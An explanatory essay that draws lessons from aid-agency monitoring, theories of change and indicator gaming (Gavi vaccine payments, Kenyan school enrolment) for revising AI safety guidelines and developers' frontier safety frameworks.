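# Lessons from aid monitoring and evaluation for adaptive AI governance

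## How aid agencies check their work, and what an iterative AI guideline is

Monitoring and evaluation means finding out whether a public programme does what its funders meant it to do. Aid agencies, which spend one country's taxes on clinics, schools and farms in another, have run formal systems for it since about 1970. In recent years governments, international bodies and AI companies have published guidelines for artificial intelligence and promised to revise them as evidence comes in. To do so, they need ways to notice when a rule has failed and to act on it. Aid agencies have long tried to build both, with mixed results.

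### A vaccination programme, step by step

Suppose a foreign donor pays a health ministry to vaccinate children against measles in one rural district. Evaluators call the vaccine, refrigerators and nurses that the ministry pays for the programme's *inputs*. The 50,000 doses the nurses give are an *output*, something the programme delivers and its own staff control. The share of the district's children who are immune then rises from 50 to 85 percent. This is an *outcome*, a change in the people the programme reached. *Impact* is the lasting effect that would not have happened without the programme, in this case the deaths it prevented.

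A programme's impact depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose measles killed 200 children a year before a programme began and 80 a year three years later. Over the same period, deaths in similar districts without the programme fell from 200 to 120, because families ate better or a new road shortened the trip to hospital. Deaths fell by 120 a year with the programme and would have fallen by 80 anyway, so its impact is 40 lives a year. That figure depends on the other districts being truly alike.

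These terms largely follow the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The main donor governments coordinate their aid through the OECD and use the glossary as their common vocabulary. The OECD uses "impacts" a little more loosely, for any ultimate or longer-term effect, and treats what caused the effect as a separate question. The stricter sense is more useful for judging whether a rule works.

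*Monitoring* is the routine collection of data while a programme runs, such as the nurses' monthly tallies, the refrigerators' temperature logs and the accounts. *Evaluation* is a periodic judgement of whether the programme worked and why. A team might arrive in the third year, survey families and look at the comparison districts. Both rely on *indicators*, quantities that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. A nurse cannot see immunity, so the ministry counts doses. The OECD warns that even an accurately measured indicator is only approximate and needs interpretation. For example, some of the 50,000 doses may have spoiled in the heat, and some children may have had two.

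Cost determines much of what an agency knows about its work. Binnendijk (1999), in *Results Based Management in the Development Co-operation Agencies*, a review of seven donor agencies for the OECD, found that data become more expensive and less frequent along the chain from inputs to outputs, outcomes and impact. Project staff record inputs and outputs continuously. Agencies typically gather outcome data about once a year, through small surveys or conversations with the people served. They measure impact every few years, because it usually takes a large sample survey. The earliest figures are therefore the least useful for judging impact, such as whether fewer children die.

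### From the logframe to the end of USAID

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the US government's main aid agency, hired consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. According to Practical Concepts Incorporated's manual on its method, *The Logical Framework* (1979), the consultants found project plans too vague to compare with what had happened. Managers justified projects by their ultimate benefits but declined responsibility for those benefits because too much lay outside their control. Evaluators had no agreed targets, so they relied on their own ideas of good and bad, and evaluations turned into quarrels.

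The consultants' remedy was a one-page table with four rows and four columns, which agencies came to call the *logframe*. From bottom to top, the rows are inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. The columns give a description of each level, the indicators that would show success, the source of the data, and the assumptions that must hold for that level to lead to the next. Together the rows form a chain of hypotheses. In the manual's example of a rice project, trained farmers, a credit system and a working supply of fertiliser and seed should raise production, and higher production should raise farm incomes, as long as prices hold and farmers can store and transport the crop. The consultants wanted even the assumptions to be checkable, and suggested replacing "rainfall supply adequate" with ten inches of rain between May and October.

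They also limited what a manager had to answer for. A manager who failed to turn inputs into outputs had to justify the failure. To achieve the project's purpose, the manager only had to do what a reasonable person would do. This is fair to managers, but it also means that if the outputs are delivered and nothing improves, no project manager has to explain why.

USAID tested the logframe in 1970 and brought it into 30 country programmes by the end of 1971. Canada's aid agency tried it in 1974 and decided a year later to use it worldwide. According to Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, it later spread to Germany's aid agency, several United Nations programmes and the European Union, which made it a formal requirement in the 1990s. Practical Concepts Incorporated hoped the logframe would shift evaluation from assigning blame to planning.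 The firm cited the method's use in hundreds of projects as proof that it was sound, but this is evidence of popularity and doesn't show whether those projects did any better.

During the 1990s donors extended the same thinking from single projects to whole agencies, under the name *results-based management*. Budgets were falling, voters doubted that aid achieved much, and governments were reforming their public services. An agency that managed by results would set objectives, choose indicators and targets, collect data, report against the targets, add evaluations, and use all of it to make decisions. Measuring results seems to have displaced some of the evaluations that explained them. Binnendijk reports that USAID's country offices and other operating units produced 489 evaluations in fiscal year 1994 and 70 in fiscal year 1998, after USAID introduced agency-wide rules on performance reporting.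 Binnendijk suspected that reporting and evaluation competed for staff time. Shrinking aid budgets may also have contributed to the fall.

The next push came from people who wanted to measure impact in the strict sense. *When Will We Ever Learn* (Savedoff, Levine and Birdsall, 2006), the report of a working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, complained that after decades of spending the world knew little about the net effect of most social programmes. It cited a review of 127 studies of community health financing, covering 258 schemes, in which only two studies supported firm conclusions about access to health services. The working group blamed incentives. An impact evaluation has to start with the programme, when staff are busy launching it, and one agency pays for it, while the benefit comes years later and goes to everybody. The number of evaluations did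 grow, and Manning, Goldman and Hernández Licona (2020), in *The impact of impact evaluation*, counted more than 500 new ones a year.

In the 2010s reformers turned to a different problem, that projects kept to their plans even after circumstances had changed. The OECD defines *adaptive management* as a structured way of learning, testing assumptions and adjusting actions as new information arrives. USAID wrote a version of it into its operating rules in 2016 and called it "collaborating, learning and adapting".

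USAID did not last another decade. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid so that officials could review its efficiency and its fit with foreign policy. In March, after a six-week review, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the administration was cancelling 83 percent of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over the rest on 1 July 2025. Six weeks is too short to carry out new evaluations of thousands of programmes, though the reviewers may have used earlier findings. Britain meanwhile announced that it would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027.

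### Accountability and learning

Donors evaluate their work for two reasons. *Accountability* means answering to groups such as taxpayers, a parliament or a board for how they used money or authority, and reporting the results fairly even when they are bad. *Learning* means finding out what to do differently next time. Most agencies say they have both aims and expect the same system to serve them.

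Binnendijk explains why this is difficult. A parliament wants annual figures, evidence that the agency caused them, and independent verification. Outputs meet those demands far better than impacts do, so managers report outputs. But a manager who wants to improve a programme needs to know why something happened, can use rough data if they come quickly, and learns most by taking part in the assessment. In the measles programme, the ministry reports 50,000 doses each December. The nurse who knows that the refrigerator fails every April has little reason to write that down in a document that may decide next year's budget. Binnendijk therefore cautions against linking funding mechanically to performance, since this can discourage honest reporting.

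Scholars disagree about how deeply accountability and learning conflict in aid evaluation. In *Accountability versus learning in aid evaluation*, Reinertsen, Bjorkdahl and McNeill describe positions ranging from "the two aims support each other" to "nobody can reconcile them". They stop short of the most pessimistic view, but they found real trade-offs in Sweden and Norway and argue that agencies should admit them. A 2017 brief from Sweden's expert group for aid studies (EBA) rests on work by the same three scholars, so it adds detail more than independent support. It concludes that evaluation reports may clearly serve accountability but do much less for learning, and that people often learn more from taking part in an evaluation than from its report. The World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016), a separate source, found that the Bank's self-evaluations also mainly served reporting and accountability.

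### Guidelines that their issuers promise to revise

An *iterative guideline* is a rule, code or framework for AI that its issuer says will change as evidence accumulates. Issuers write them because of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma" (cited in Xavier, 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*). A government that acts early may entrench a weak or badly aimed rule, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Promising to revise the rule lets the issuer act now and correct it later. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, call this approach adaptive governance, an idea they take from environmental policy. They concede that companies may not know what next year's rules will be, and that frequent revision may give the regulated industry more chances to shape them.

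Several governments have issued voluntary frameworks of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and called it a "living document". NIST promised regular reviews, with a formal round of public input no later than 2028. The first call for a substantial change came from the White House, which in July 2025 asked for a revision that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That request had nothing to do with whether the framework reduces risk. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the ministries that wrote them also call a "living document", appeared in April 2024 and reached version 1.1 in March 2025. Singapore has mostly added new documents to old ones. It published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020, followed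 by separate frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in 2026.

The European Union has tied its guideline to a statute. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act tells the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate the code's review as appropriate, but sets no deadline. The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can amend this threshold without passing a new law. Reuel and Undheim criticised the Act for using the threshold with no provision for updating it, but this criticism does not fit the final text.

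Other guidelines come from international bodies. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, for example, companies answer the OECD's questions about how they follow a G7 code of conduct. Developers also write their own guidelines. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The earliest was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework as a "beta" in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Google DeepMind described the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, as exploratory, and revised it twice in 2025. Each company decides when to change the policy it has to follow, but a law that California passed in September 2025 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification when they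 change them materially.

Issuers usually do not say what would lead them to revise a framework. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared the adaptation mechanisms in American, Chinese and European frameworks and found that none specified what kind of information would prompt a revision. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before it added a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. The three researchers do not always consider this a defect, since rules that try to foresee every contingency also have failings. Developers' frameworks do contain thresholds, levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but these differ from a *review trigger*, an event that obliges the issuer to reconsider the framework.

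### The feedback cycle

For example, a rule might require developers to test each new model, before release, for the ability to help with cyberattacks. The issuer starts from the theory that tests will expose dangerous models, developers will add safeguards, and attackers will get less help. It picks indicators, such as the number of models tested or the number of attacks in which investigators find traces of AI. Developers send in reports, and somebody outside the companies, perhaps a government institute, repeats a sample of the tests and compares the results with the reports. The issuer then decides what the findings mean and whether to act on them. If it acts, it revises the rule and the theory behind it, and the next round starts from the revised versions.

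The aid terms apply directly to AI guidelines. A published test report is an output, a developer delaying a release to fix a fault is an outcome, and the attacks the rule prevents are its impact. Much less is known about outcomes and impact than about outputs. Company frameworks, codes of practice and incident-reporting schemes have multiplied, but Xavier, citing the same safety report, notes that evidence of their real-world effectiveness remains limited.

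The cycle fails if any step fails. Even an excellent audit changes nothing if nobody with authority acts on it, and a quick revision does no good if it rests on false reports. The seven aid agencies that Binnendijk reviewed were weakest in the later steps. They had the most experience with measuring performance, some with reporting it, and the least with using the results to manage.

### How far the comparison holds

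Aid is a useful comparison for AI governance partly because, as the OECD observes, its decision makers are often removed from day-to-day implementation. A regulator in Brussels or Washington is similarly removed from an AI company's testing team. Results are also hard to measure in both fields. Donors often work on institutions and policy reform, where results can't be counted the way vaccine doses can, and they are usually one small influence among many. Issuers of AI guidelines want to prevent harm, and a harm that did not happen leaves no record. In both fields, a bad report can hurt the people who write it. A project manager may lose funding, and a company may face a delayed release or bad press. Aspen Digital has already drawn the parallel for AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to rank models. Its example from development is the rise in school enrolment in countries where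 more than half of ten-year-olds could not read a simple text. Aspen Digital is promoting its own benchmark project, and its article relies on an analogy, so it shows only that the resemblance is plausible.

The comparison is weakest on speed. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow 64- to 125-fold in the three years that the measles evaluation took, and an evaluator could end up judging a rule by its effect on models that nobody uses any more. A donor can also compare hundreds of projects and drop the worst, while an AI regulator deals with a handful of powerful companies that, as Reuel and Undheim point out, hold most of the expertise. If a rule binds all of them at once, the regulator has no untreated group to compare them with, as an aid evaluator might have in a neighbouring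 district, and impact in the strict sense becomes very hard to estimate. An AI company that reports a failure may also give its rivals an advantage, a risk that a health ministry doesn't face. The company usually doesn't depend on the regulator for money either, so the regulator has to work through fines, access to the market or the company's reputation.

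## Theories of change: writing down how a rule is supposed to work

A *theory of change* is a written account of the steps and assumptions by which an action is supposed to achieve its goal. It comes first in the feedback cycle. An issuer who has written one knows which indicators are worth tracking and where to look for the fault when results fall short.

The idea came from American programmes against urban poverty. In the early 1990s private foundations funded "comprehensive community initiatives", which worked on schools, health care, housing and jobs in one neighbourhood at the same time. Evaluators struggled to judge them, because neighbourhoods change for many reasons and nobody could assign whole neighbourhoods to a programme by lottery. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss proposed testing the reasoning behind each programme one step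 at a time. Weiss argued that every policy amounts to a theory that doing A will bring about B.

Weiss's example is a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people. For it to work, they have to hear about it, sign up and keep attending. Trainers have to teach well, trainees have to learn the skills and look for work, local employers have to want those skills, and the new workers have to stay in their jobs. Weiss listed more than a dozen of these "micro-steps" and observed that many of them often fail, which is one reason even the best programmes raised employment by only about 5 to 10 percent. An evaluator who only compares employment rates learns that the gain was small. One who follows the steps can also learn whether trainees dropped out or finished the course and found no vacancies. Better teaching might help if they dropped out, but not if there were no vacancies.

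### How to build one

Connell and Kubisch (1998), in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach*, advise planners to start with the goal and work backwards. In the measles programme the goal is fewer deaths. For deaths to fall, more children must become immune. To become immune, they must receive working doses, so parents must bring them to a clinic that has kept its vaccine cold. Each step depends on assumptions. Parents must know when the clinic is open and have time to go, the refrigerator needs electricity, and the nurses must reach children who are not already immune. The planners then write down what would show each assumption to be wrong, such as a temperature log above the safe limit, or a blood survey showing far fewer immune children than the number of doses suggests. They estimate the cost of the activities last, and if they cannot raise the money, they must choose a smaller goal.

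Not every step needs testing. Weiss points out that evaluators of a stop-smoking programme count how many participants quit but don't study whether quitting is healthy, because researchers settled that long ago. Evaluators can save their budget for the doubtful steps, which are usually in the middle. Connell and Kubisch found that community groups easily agreed on long-term goals and first activities but had trouble saying what should happen in between, and that groups asked about their fifth year often told evaluators to ask again in the fourth.

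Connell and Kubisch also want the theory written in advance. Evaluators and programme staff are good at explaining results convincingly after the fact, and they can make such an explanation fit any result. Even a theory written in advance can be too vague to be disproved. Weiss warned that evaluators may have no way to decide whether the evidence supports a theory unless the people who wrote it spell out what they do *not* mean and do not assume.

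A theory of change resembles a logframe, which also has a chain of levels and a column for assumptions. For *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, commissioned by Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), Vogel (2012) interviewed staff at 25 aid organisations. Many saw the theory of change as a return to what the logframe's inventors had wanted, before donors turned the logframe into a contract that was hard to alter. In weak logframes, staff used the assumptions column for anything that looked too hard, such as "policymakers will read the research", and then treated it as someone else's responsibility. Interviewees also complained of a "missing middle", because a logframe lists outputs in one row and outcomes in the next without explaining how the project gets from one to the other. That explanation is the main content of a theory of change.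 A theory of change can also describe several routes to the same goal, and Weiss recommends following each route until the evidence for it runs out.

### The Bangladesh nutrition project

*Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) describes how evaluators traced the whole causal chain of the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, which the World Bank supported. The project set up village weighing stations where mothers brought their infants every week. A local woman trained as a "community nutrition practitioner" charted each child's weight against its age. Children who were malnourished or growing too slowly received extra food, and their mothers received advice. Pregnant women received both. The planners expected most of the benefit to come from the advice. They blamed malnutrition on ignorance more than poverty, because it occurred even in the richest fifth of families and some women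 believed that they should eat less during pregnancy.

The project's monitoring data showed large falls in malnutrition, so about halfway through, before any evaluation, the Bank decided to expand the project into a national programme. The charity Save the Children then compared project areas with other areas and found no difference. The Bank's evaluation department, where White worked on the study, matched children in the project with similar children from a national survey. It found no significant effect on nutrition overall, though the most malnourished children benefited. Malnutrition had been falling across the country as rice harvests and incomes rose and rice became cheaper.

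To find out why the project had made so little difference, the evaluators checked its assumptions in turn. The first held, since about 90 percent of eligible women brought their children to be weighed. The project went wrong first in advising mothers, who often did not decide what the family ate. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and when a wife lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law managed domestic matters. In the more conservative areas, women who lived with a mother-in-law were also less likely to take part in the project.

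The evaluators then checked whether the programme had admitted the right children. They gave the nutrition practitioners some of the charts used in their own training, and most could not tell from them which children to admit. As a result, the project fed many children who did not need help and missed others who did. Some of the food also did not add to what the intended recipients ate, because families gave it to somebody else, particularly when it was meant for pregnant women, or served it in place of a normal meal.

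The advice significantly improved women's knowledge of good nutrition, but many didn't act on it. Some were too poor to eat more during pregnancy, and one group told the evaluators that they might change their habits once their mothers-in-law had died. Even women who followed all the advice could have done little about low birth weight, which depends mostly on the mother's weight *before* pregnancy.

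The evaluators could therefore recommend specific changes: advising husbands and mothers-in-law too, concentrating on the most malnourished children, and training the practitioners better. They also warned that the project was very expensive and would be hard to scale up. The Bank's nutrition team nevertheless went ahead with the national programme on the old model, which it believed had already worked in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Three years later the programme was failing, and it closed early. The Bank's closing report recommended reforms much like those the evaluators had proposed two years earlier. White was one of the evaluators, so he has a stake in the story, but the closing report supports his account.

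The evaluators used the comparison group to find out that the project had failed and the chain to find out where. An AI regulator who lacks a comparison group can still check individual links in the chain, just as no control group is needed to test whether a practitioner can read a growth chart.

One well-told case does not show that the method usually works that well. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) reviewed six published evaluations of this type in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* and found that the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory. In at least one of the six, though, following the theory showed that parts of the programme were unnecessary.

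### Written for the donor, then left on a shelf

DFID began using theories of change formally in 2010, and within a few years most donors required one with every proposal. Valters (2014), in *Theories of Change in International Development*, drew on field research at the Asia Foundation, a development organisation, in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. Staff often found writing a theory helpful because it gave them more freedom than a logframe to explain their programmes. But some of their theories reflected the donor's interests more than the lives of the people affected. Valters thinks this is because of incentives, since an organisation that tells a donor how unpredictable its work is may not get the money. One theory from the Philippines held that if the Foundation supported community efforts to improve relations with the security forces, violence would become rarer and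 less severe. This is plausible, but readers can't tell from it how much violence, by what date, would prove it wrong.

Things often get worse after the donor approves the proposal. Valters (2015) reports in *Theories of Change* that many organisations finish the theory at the start of a project and then leave it unused. The evidence behind it is often weak and selective, and a formal document can give the false impression that someone has thought the programme through. Vogel's interviewees called many of the theories they had seen superficial, and felt strongly that donors should not make them compulsory, because staff would then fill them in merely to comply. This evidence comes from interviews and case studies, so it cannot establish what share of theories goes unused.

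Some organisations do revisit their theories of change. Ladner's *Strategy Testing* (2015) describes a routine of that name that the Asia Foundation developed. At intervals a team pauses its daily work, reviews what it has learned, asks whether its assumptions still hold, and rewrites the theory if they don't. The team sets the dates by the pace of the programme, not the donor's reporting calendar. By 2015 the Foundation had completed four rounds across 10 countries. Its *The Strategy Testing Workbook* (2024) is a manual for staff and partners who still use the routine.

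The Foundation designed strategy testing for problems whose solution nobody knows in advance. One of its programmes tried to cut the price of internet access in Bangladesh by opening the market to competition, which depended on politicians and companies whose behaviour was hard to predict. Ladner considers ordinary monitoring good enough for a vaccination programme, where the causes are well understood. She also found strategy testing slow and laborious, and of little use to a team that is not free to change course.

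Ladner was describing the Foundation's own method in its own publication, but an outside researcher also sat in on a session in Cambodia and, in the Oxfam blog post *Of Sasquatches and Flexible Programming*, judged it a genuine attempt to adapt. The researcher compared flexible aid programmes to the sasquatch, a legendary ape-man that people often report but rarely see. So the practice exists, but it seems to be unusual.

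A team that may rewrite its theory whenever events contradict it can never be shown to be wrong. Connell and Kubisch therefore wanted the theory to respond to events but still give funders something to judge the programme by. Valters suggests a more practical answer, keeping every earlier version. Anyone can then compare what the team expected with what happened, and see when it changed its mind.

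### Anthropic's theory of change, and its verdict

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) set out the theory of change behind its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and judged how well that theory had held up. The policy's if-then commitments tied stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to capability thresholds such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards much stronger models would need. It hoped the policy would reduce risk through four mechanisms.

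One was an *internal forcing function*. If staff could not launch a model without certain safeguards, the whole company would work harder to build them. Anthropic counts this as a success. To meet its third safety level, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It turned on the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Outsiders can see that the classifiers exist but cannot know whether Anthropic would have built them without the policy. The company is better placed to judge, though it has an interest in the answer.

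Another was a *race to the top*, in which other developers would copy the policy and governments might later write similar requirements into law. Anthropic counts this as a success too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within months, and some other companies now have classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require or encourage published frameworks. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was also urging developers to adopt such policies in 2023, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. Most of the evidence also concerns documents, which are outputs. The classifiers are better evidence because they are a change in what developers do.

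Anthropic also hoped to create *consensus about risks*. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. This mostly did not happen. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them is weak evidence that a model would help somebody make a weapon, so the company cannot argue convincingly that the risk is high either.

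To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large *wet-lab* trial, conducted in a working laboratory with real materials. The results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. That may have been sensible, but a company that is unsure whether the safeguards are needed has a weak case for asking its competitors to accept the same burden.

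The last mechanism was *coordination with governments*. Anthropic knew that it could not meet some of the later safety levels alone, such as those that required protecting a model from the best-resourced foreign intelligence services. The think tank RAND has called the security this would take "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would recognise the danger in time and help. By February 2026 it judged that government action had been slow and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. This mechanism depended heavily on the consensus about risks, because governments had less reason to act while the evidence was ambiguous.

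Anthropic did several things here that aid agencies often fail to do. It published the mechanisms, gave a separate verdict on each, and admitted that two of the four had mostly failed. It also changed the policy as a result, and no longer commits to pausing unilaterally. The World Bank's nutrition team, by comparison, kept presenting its project as a success after its own evaluators had found otherwise.

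However, the exercise falls short of what Weiss, and Connell and Kubisch, had in mind. Anthropic calls its list of mechanisms a "rough description" of what it had hoped for, and attaches no measures or dates to it. For example, it does not specify how many competitors had to adopt a similar policy, how similar, or by when, for the race to the top to count as a success. Without criteria set in advance, almost any imitation can count as success.

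Anthropic also credits the two successes to the policy and blames the failures mainly on the immature science of testing and the political climate. The theory rested on assumptions about both. The company needed tests that could show when a model had crossed a threshold, just as the Bangladesh project needed practitioners who could read a growth chart. If Anthropic had written down this assumption in 2023 and set a date for checking it, its staff might have confronted the problem sooner. Better training could have fixed the problem in Bangladesh, but nobody yet knows how to build the tests Anthropic needs.

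Anthropic also judged its own theory. The revised policy changes this slightly. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Those circumstances did not yet apply to its models in February 2026, though the company was running trial reviews. It will also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them.

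### A theory of change for published safety frameworks

Suppose a law requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The goal is for fewer people to cause severe harm with the help of AI. Working back from that goal gives five steps, each with a testable assumption.

| Step | Assumption | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. | The text is precise enough for outsiders to check. | Two independent reviewers read the same framework, look at the same model release, and disagree about whether the developer complied. |
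| Developers test each model for these capabilities before release. | The tests give a clear answer in time. | For most models near a threshold, testers cannot say which side it is on, or they finish after a stronger model is out. |
| Developers add the required safeguards to models that cross a threshold. | Developers follow their frameworks even when this delays a product. | A developer releases a model that has crossed a threshold without the safeguards. |
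| The safeguards prevent users from getting dangerous help. | Skilled attackers cannot get around them with moderate effort. | A hired team extracts the blocked information in under 100 hours. |
| Fewer people cause severe harm. | People whom the safeguards stop cannot get the same help elsewhere. | Within six months, a model without these safeguards does as well on the same tests. |

The figures are examples, and an issuer might reasonably choose others, as long as it does so before the results come in. None of the five assumptions is as well established as the link between quitting smoking and better health, so an evaluator would need to check them all.

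On Anthropic's evidence, the assumption about testing has already failed for biological risks. Anthropic added the safeguards when its tests were unclear, and the issuer could change the rule to require developers to do the same. That row of the theory would then assume that developers will admit to being unsure, which they have reasons not to do. The assumption about precise wording is the easiest to check. Two reviewers could do it in a few days using frameworks that are already public. If they cannot agree on what a framework requires, nobody can tell whether its developer has followed it.

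## How indicators are gamed when money or reputation depends on them

An issuer with a theory of change knows which steps to watch, but needs an indicator for each. An indicator can be a fair guide while nobody has a stake in it. Once a budget or a reputation depends on it, the people responsible for it gain from improving it, whether or not anything else improves. *Gaming* is improving an indicator without improving what it stands for.

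If the ministry running the measles programme paid nurses a bonus for every dose, nurses could record doses they never gave. They could also report honestly but spend all their time on injections and stop checking the refrigerator. Or the district head could press the clerk who adds up the tallies to settle every doubtful entry in the district's favour. An auditor who visited the children on the list would catch the invented doses but miss the neglected refrigerator, because the nurses who neglected it did give the doses they recorded. False reporting, misdirected effort and pressure on the clerk therefore need different remedies.

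### Twenty dollars for each vaccinated child

Gavi, an international alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, began paying governments based on results in 2000. According to Gavi, it first invested in a country's immunisation services for three years, then paid $20 for each additional child who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Health ministries counted the children using their own clinics' records.

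*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared official counts with household surveys, which ask parents what vaccines their children have had and don't pay them according to their answers. In the 51 countries that received Gavi's payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional immunised children by 2006. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million, but would have paid about $150 million at $20 per child if it had used the survey estimate. According to the University of Washington's press release on the study, *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), 39 of the 51 governments overstated their progress, six of them fourfold, and eight understated it.

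Official figures and surveys would differ somewhat even without payments, because clinics lose records and count children twice. Lim and colleagues therefore looked at when the gap appeared, and found that it widened once a country received the money. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, also compared official figures with surveys. The measles vaccine provided a useful check, because clinics reported it too but Gavi's bonus did not cover it. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes how official figures for the three-dose vaccine became more exaggerated after 2000, while the exaggeration for measles stayed the same. Sloppier record-keeping is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected both vaccines.

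Sandefur and Glassman estimate that official figures overstated immunization coverage by about 5 percent across 41 African countries. Because Gavi paid for increases in coverage, even a small overstatement of coverage could greatly inflate the increase being rewarded. If coverage rises from 60 to 65 percent and the health ministry reports 70, it overstates coverage by 8 percent and the increase by 100 percent.

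Gavi replied that no single gold standard exists for measuring results, and that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering each dose. It had chosen official counts because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen governments' own data systems. It also suspended payments while a group of experts examined the evidence. A commentary from the Center for Global Development suggested that the truth probably lay between the two sources, since mothers forget doses and health workers sometimes tick a box without giving the injection, but it accepted that the official figures were too high.

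Later research confirms that surveys can be badly wrong, sometimes in the other direction. Markhof reports in *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought?* that survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination in 36 poorer countries were on average 47 percent higher than official records. The surveys had often interviewed heads of households, who are not typical of the population. When Markhof and colleagues chose more representative respondents in experiments in several African countries, the gap shrank by 42 percent. They suspect that late or incomplete official records explain much of the rest. Household surveys are therefore imperfect too, and are useful as a check on official records mainly because the people who answer them have different reasons to be wrong.

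Weak records can also produce large gaps between official figures and survey results when countries no longer gain from exaggerating. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) describes how Ethiopian clinics have reported coverage above 95 percent since 2015, while surveys found 53 percent in 2016 and 61 percent in 2019. By then Gavi was comparing official figures with other estimates before it paid bonuses, so an inflated count was more likely to lose a country its bonus than to earn one.

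It is still unclear whether paying for results worked. If the surveys are right, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child, not $20. That may still be a good price, depending on how many of those children the clinics would have reached anyway. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis with survey data to avoid the exaggerated counts, and estimated that Gavi's support raised coverage with this vaccine by about 8 percentage points, with a range of 2 to 14. But Gavi also helps countries in other ways, so that rise can't be credited to the $20 payments alone.

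### Free schooling in Kenya

In 2003 Kenya's government abolished fees in state primary schools and began to fund the schools itself. Schools that reported more pupils got more money and more teachers. The education ministry's figures show enrolment jumping that year. Two household surveys show no rise, according to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013).

The pattern extends beyond Kenya. Sandefur and Glassman compare official and survey figures for 21 African countries in *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a Center for Global Development summary of their research. On average, official figures showed enrolment growing 3.1 percentage points more than surveys did, a bias they did not find outside Africa. The gap between the two sources was 2.4 points before governments abolished school fees, and it grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

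Head teachers may not have invented all these pupils. Schools record who registers, while surveys often ask who attended recently, and free schooling may have led more families to register children who then rarely came. Either way, the ministry could not use its own figures to learn whether free schooling had worked. In Gavi's case governments misinformed a foreign donor, whereas these schools misinformed their own government, which had the most use for accurate figures.

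### How large a fine has to be

An obvious response to false reporting is to check some of the reports and punish the false ones. Suppose a ministry can earn $20 by reporting a vaccination that never happened. If an auditor catches this, the ministry loses the $20 and pays a fine.

With a 5 percent chance of detection, the ministry keeps the $20 in 19 cases out of 20 and pays the fine in the other one. Those 19 payments total $380, so the fine must exceed $380 to make lying unprofitable. With a 20 percent chance, the ministry keeps the money in four cases out of five, so a fine above $80 is enough. In general, the fine must exceed the reward multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. A donor can therefore deter lying by checking more reports or by raising the fine, and doing more of one allows it to do less of the other.

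A donor that tries to save money on auditors by checking very little and fining heavily risks punishing honest ministries, because auditors make mistakes. For example, suppose a ministry truthfully reports 100,000 vaccinated children and earns $2 million. The auditor checks 5,000 of them and wrongly rejects one in ten, because the parents have forgotten the vaccination or moved away. With a fine of $380 for each of the 500 rejected children, plus the lost payments, the ministry loses $200,000, a tenth of what it earned. A large fine on a poor country's health ministry would also reduce its budget for vaccinating children.

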